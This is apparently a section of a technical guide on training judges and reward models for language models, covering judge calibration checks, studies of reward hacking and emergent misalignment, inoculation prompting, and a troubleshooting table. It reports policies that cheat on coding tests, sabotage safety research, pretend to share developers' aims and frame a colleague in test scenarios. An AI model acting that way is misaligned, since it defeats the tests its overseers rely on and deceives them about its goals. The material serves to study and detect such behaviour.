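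A developer can use checkable prompts to test the judge during a run. The judge scores answers to mathematics problems, and the developer keeps those scores out of the reward and compares them with the verifier's marks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that the scores should stay calibrated as the policy changes, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. If that share falls from 80% at the start of a run to 55% after 600 steps, the judge has become unreliable on the policy's new answers. The developer can then stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain the judge on recent answers. However, a policy may learn to fool the judge only on open-ended prompts, so good results on mathematics don't show that the judge is reliable elsewhere.

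### Cheating that spreads beyond checkable tasks

Verifiable rewards can cause more serious damage when a coding policy learns to cheat on its tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow fault produces broadly harmful behaviour.

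One explanation is that a model has learned from its training text to associate cheating with bad character. When training rewards it for cheating, it becomes more like the kind of character who cheats. This suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer implies anything about its character. This was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

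Other teams have reproduced the spread only in part. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the available cheats, all four learned to use them under most settings. Misalignment followed less consistently. In the worst of these runs, the models misbehaved in 4% to 6% of tests on average, mostly in two scenarios, one of which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. In another set of runs, where the models had learned about the cheats from documents, one model framed the colleague 65% of the time. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit, though the team tested them on only one model, which had 7 billion parameters.

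Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would normally fail. Within 24 steps, the models that learned to cheat were cheating nearly every time, and their misalignment scores rose. Models trained with inoculation prompts also cheated, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes also worked. The results on inoculation could conflict because the tests differed in model size or training problems, or because only the British test used a KL penalty.

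Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that present this kind of cheating as helpful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Asking a model about its attitudes is therefore a poor way to predict how later training will change it.

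These results all concern policies, and none of the three studies used a policy's cheating to train a reward model. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how reward hacking arises, describes the spread of hacking beyond code as an open question. The one hint about judges is that Llama rated examples of cheating more favourably after training on the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. The standards of a model that serves as its own judge could shift in a similar way. Cheating can also affect a separate judge through its training data, because a cheating solution that passes the tests enters the pairs as an example of good work.

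The first remedy is to repair the tests. Inoculation prompts are a reasonable second step for the loopholes that remain, though the British results suggest testing them on the model in question. A developer can check whether a policy cheats with Jose and Stastny's method, by including a few unrewarded problems that no honest solution can pass. Any pass is evidence of cheating. If there are many passes, the developer should test the policy's behaviour outside code and keep its recent passes out of the judge's training data.

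### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge improves on checked pairs but not on people's choices between equally correct answers | Too much weight on correctness | Add fitting caveats or kinder wording to answers and see whether their scores fall |
| The policy solves more problems but ignores instructions | Longer reasoning, or a reward that takes no account of instructions | Shorten the reasoning limit, or repeat the instruction after the reasoning |
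| The policy answers unanswerable questions or always claims near certainty | No reward for admitting doubt | Compare confidence with accuracy on subjects outside the training data, and include answerable questions to catch needless refusals |
| The preference reward rises while the verifier's pass rate falls | A reward model that favours length or polish | Count how often wrong answers win when they are longer and when they are shorter, and regrade a sample with a checker that ignores wording |
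| The training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's fall | A policy that exploits the training judge | Compare the judge's scores with a verifier's marks on unrewarded mathematics problems |
| Every judge's scores jump late in training | A weakness that the judges share | Have people read a random sample of answers |
| The pass rate on code rises suddenly | Cheating on the tests | Include problems that no honest solution can pass, and test behaviour outside code |
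| Answers meet more of the rubric but readers like them less | A gap in the rubric | Compare old and new answers without showing the rubric |
| Wrong answers outrank right ones only after the rewards are added | Mismatched reward scales | Rank the same answers by each reward separately |
| The verifier and the judge disagree mostly about unusual notation | Correct answers labelled as wrong | Have an expert settle a sample of the disagreements |
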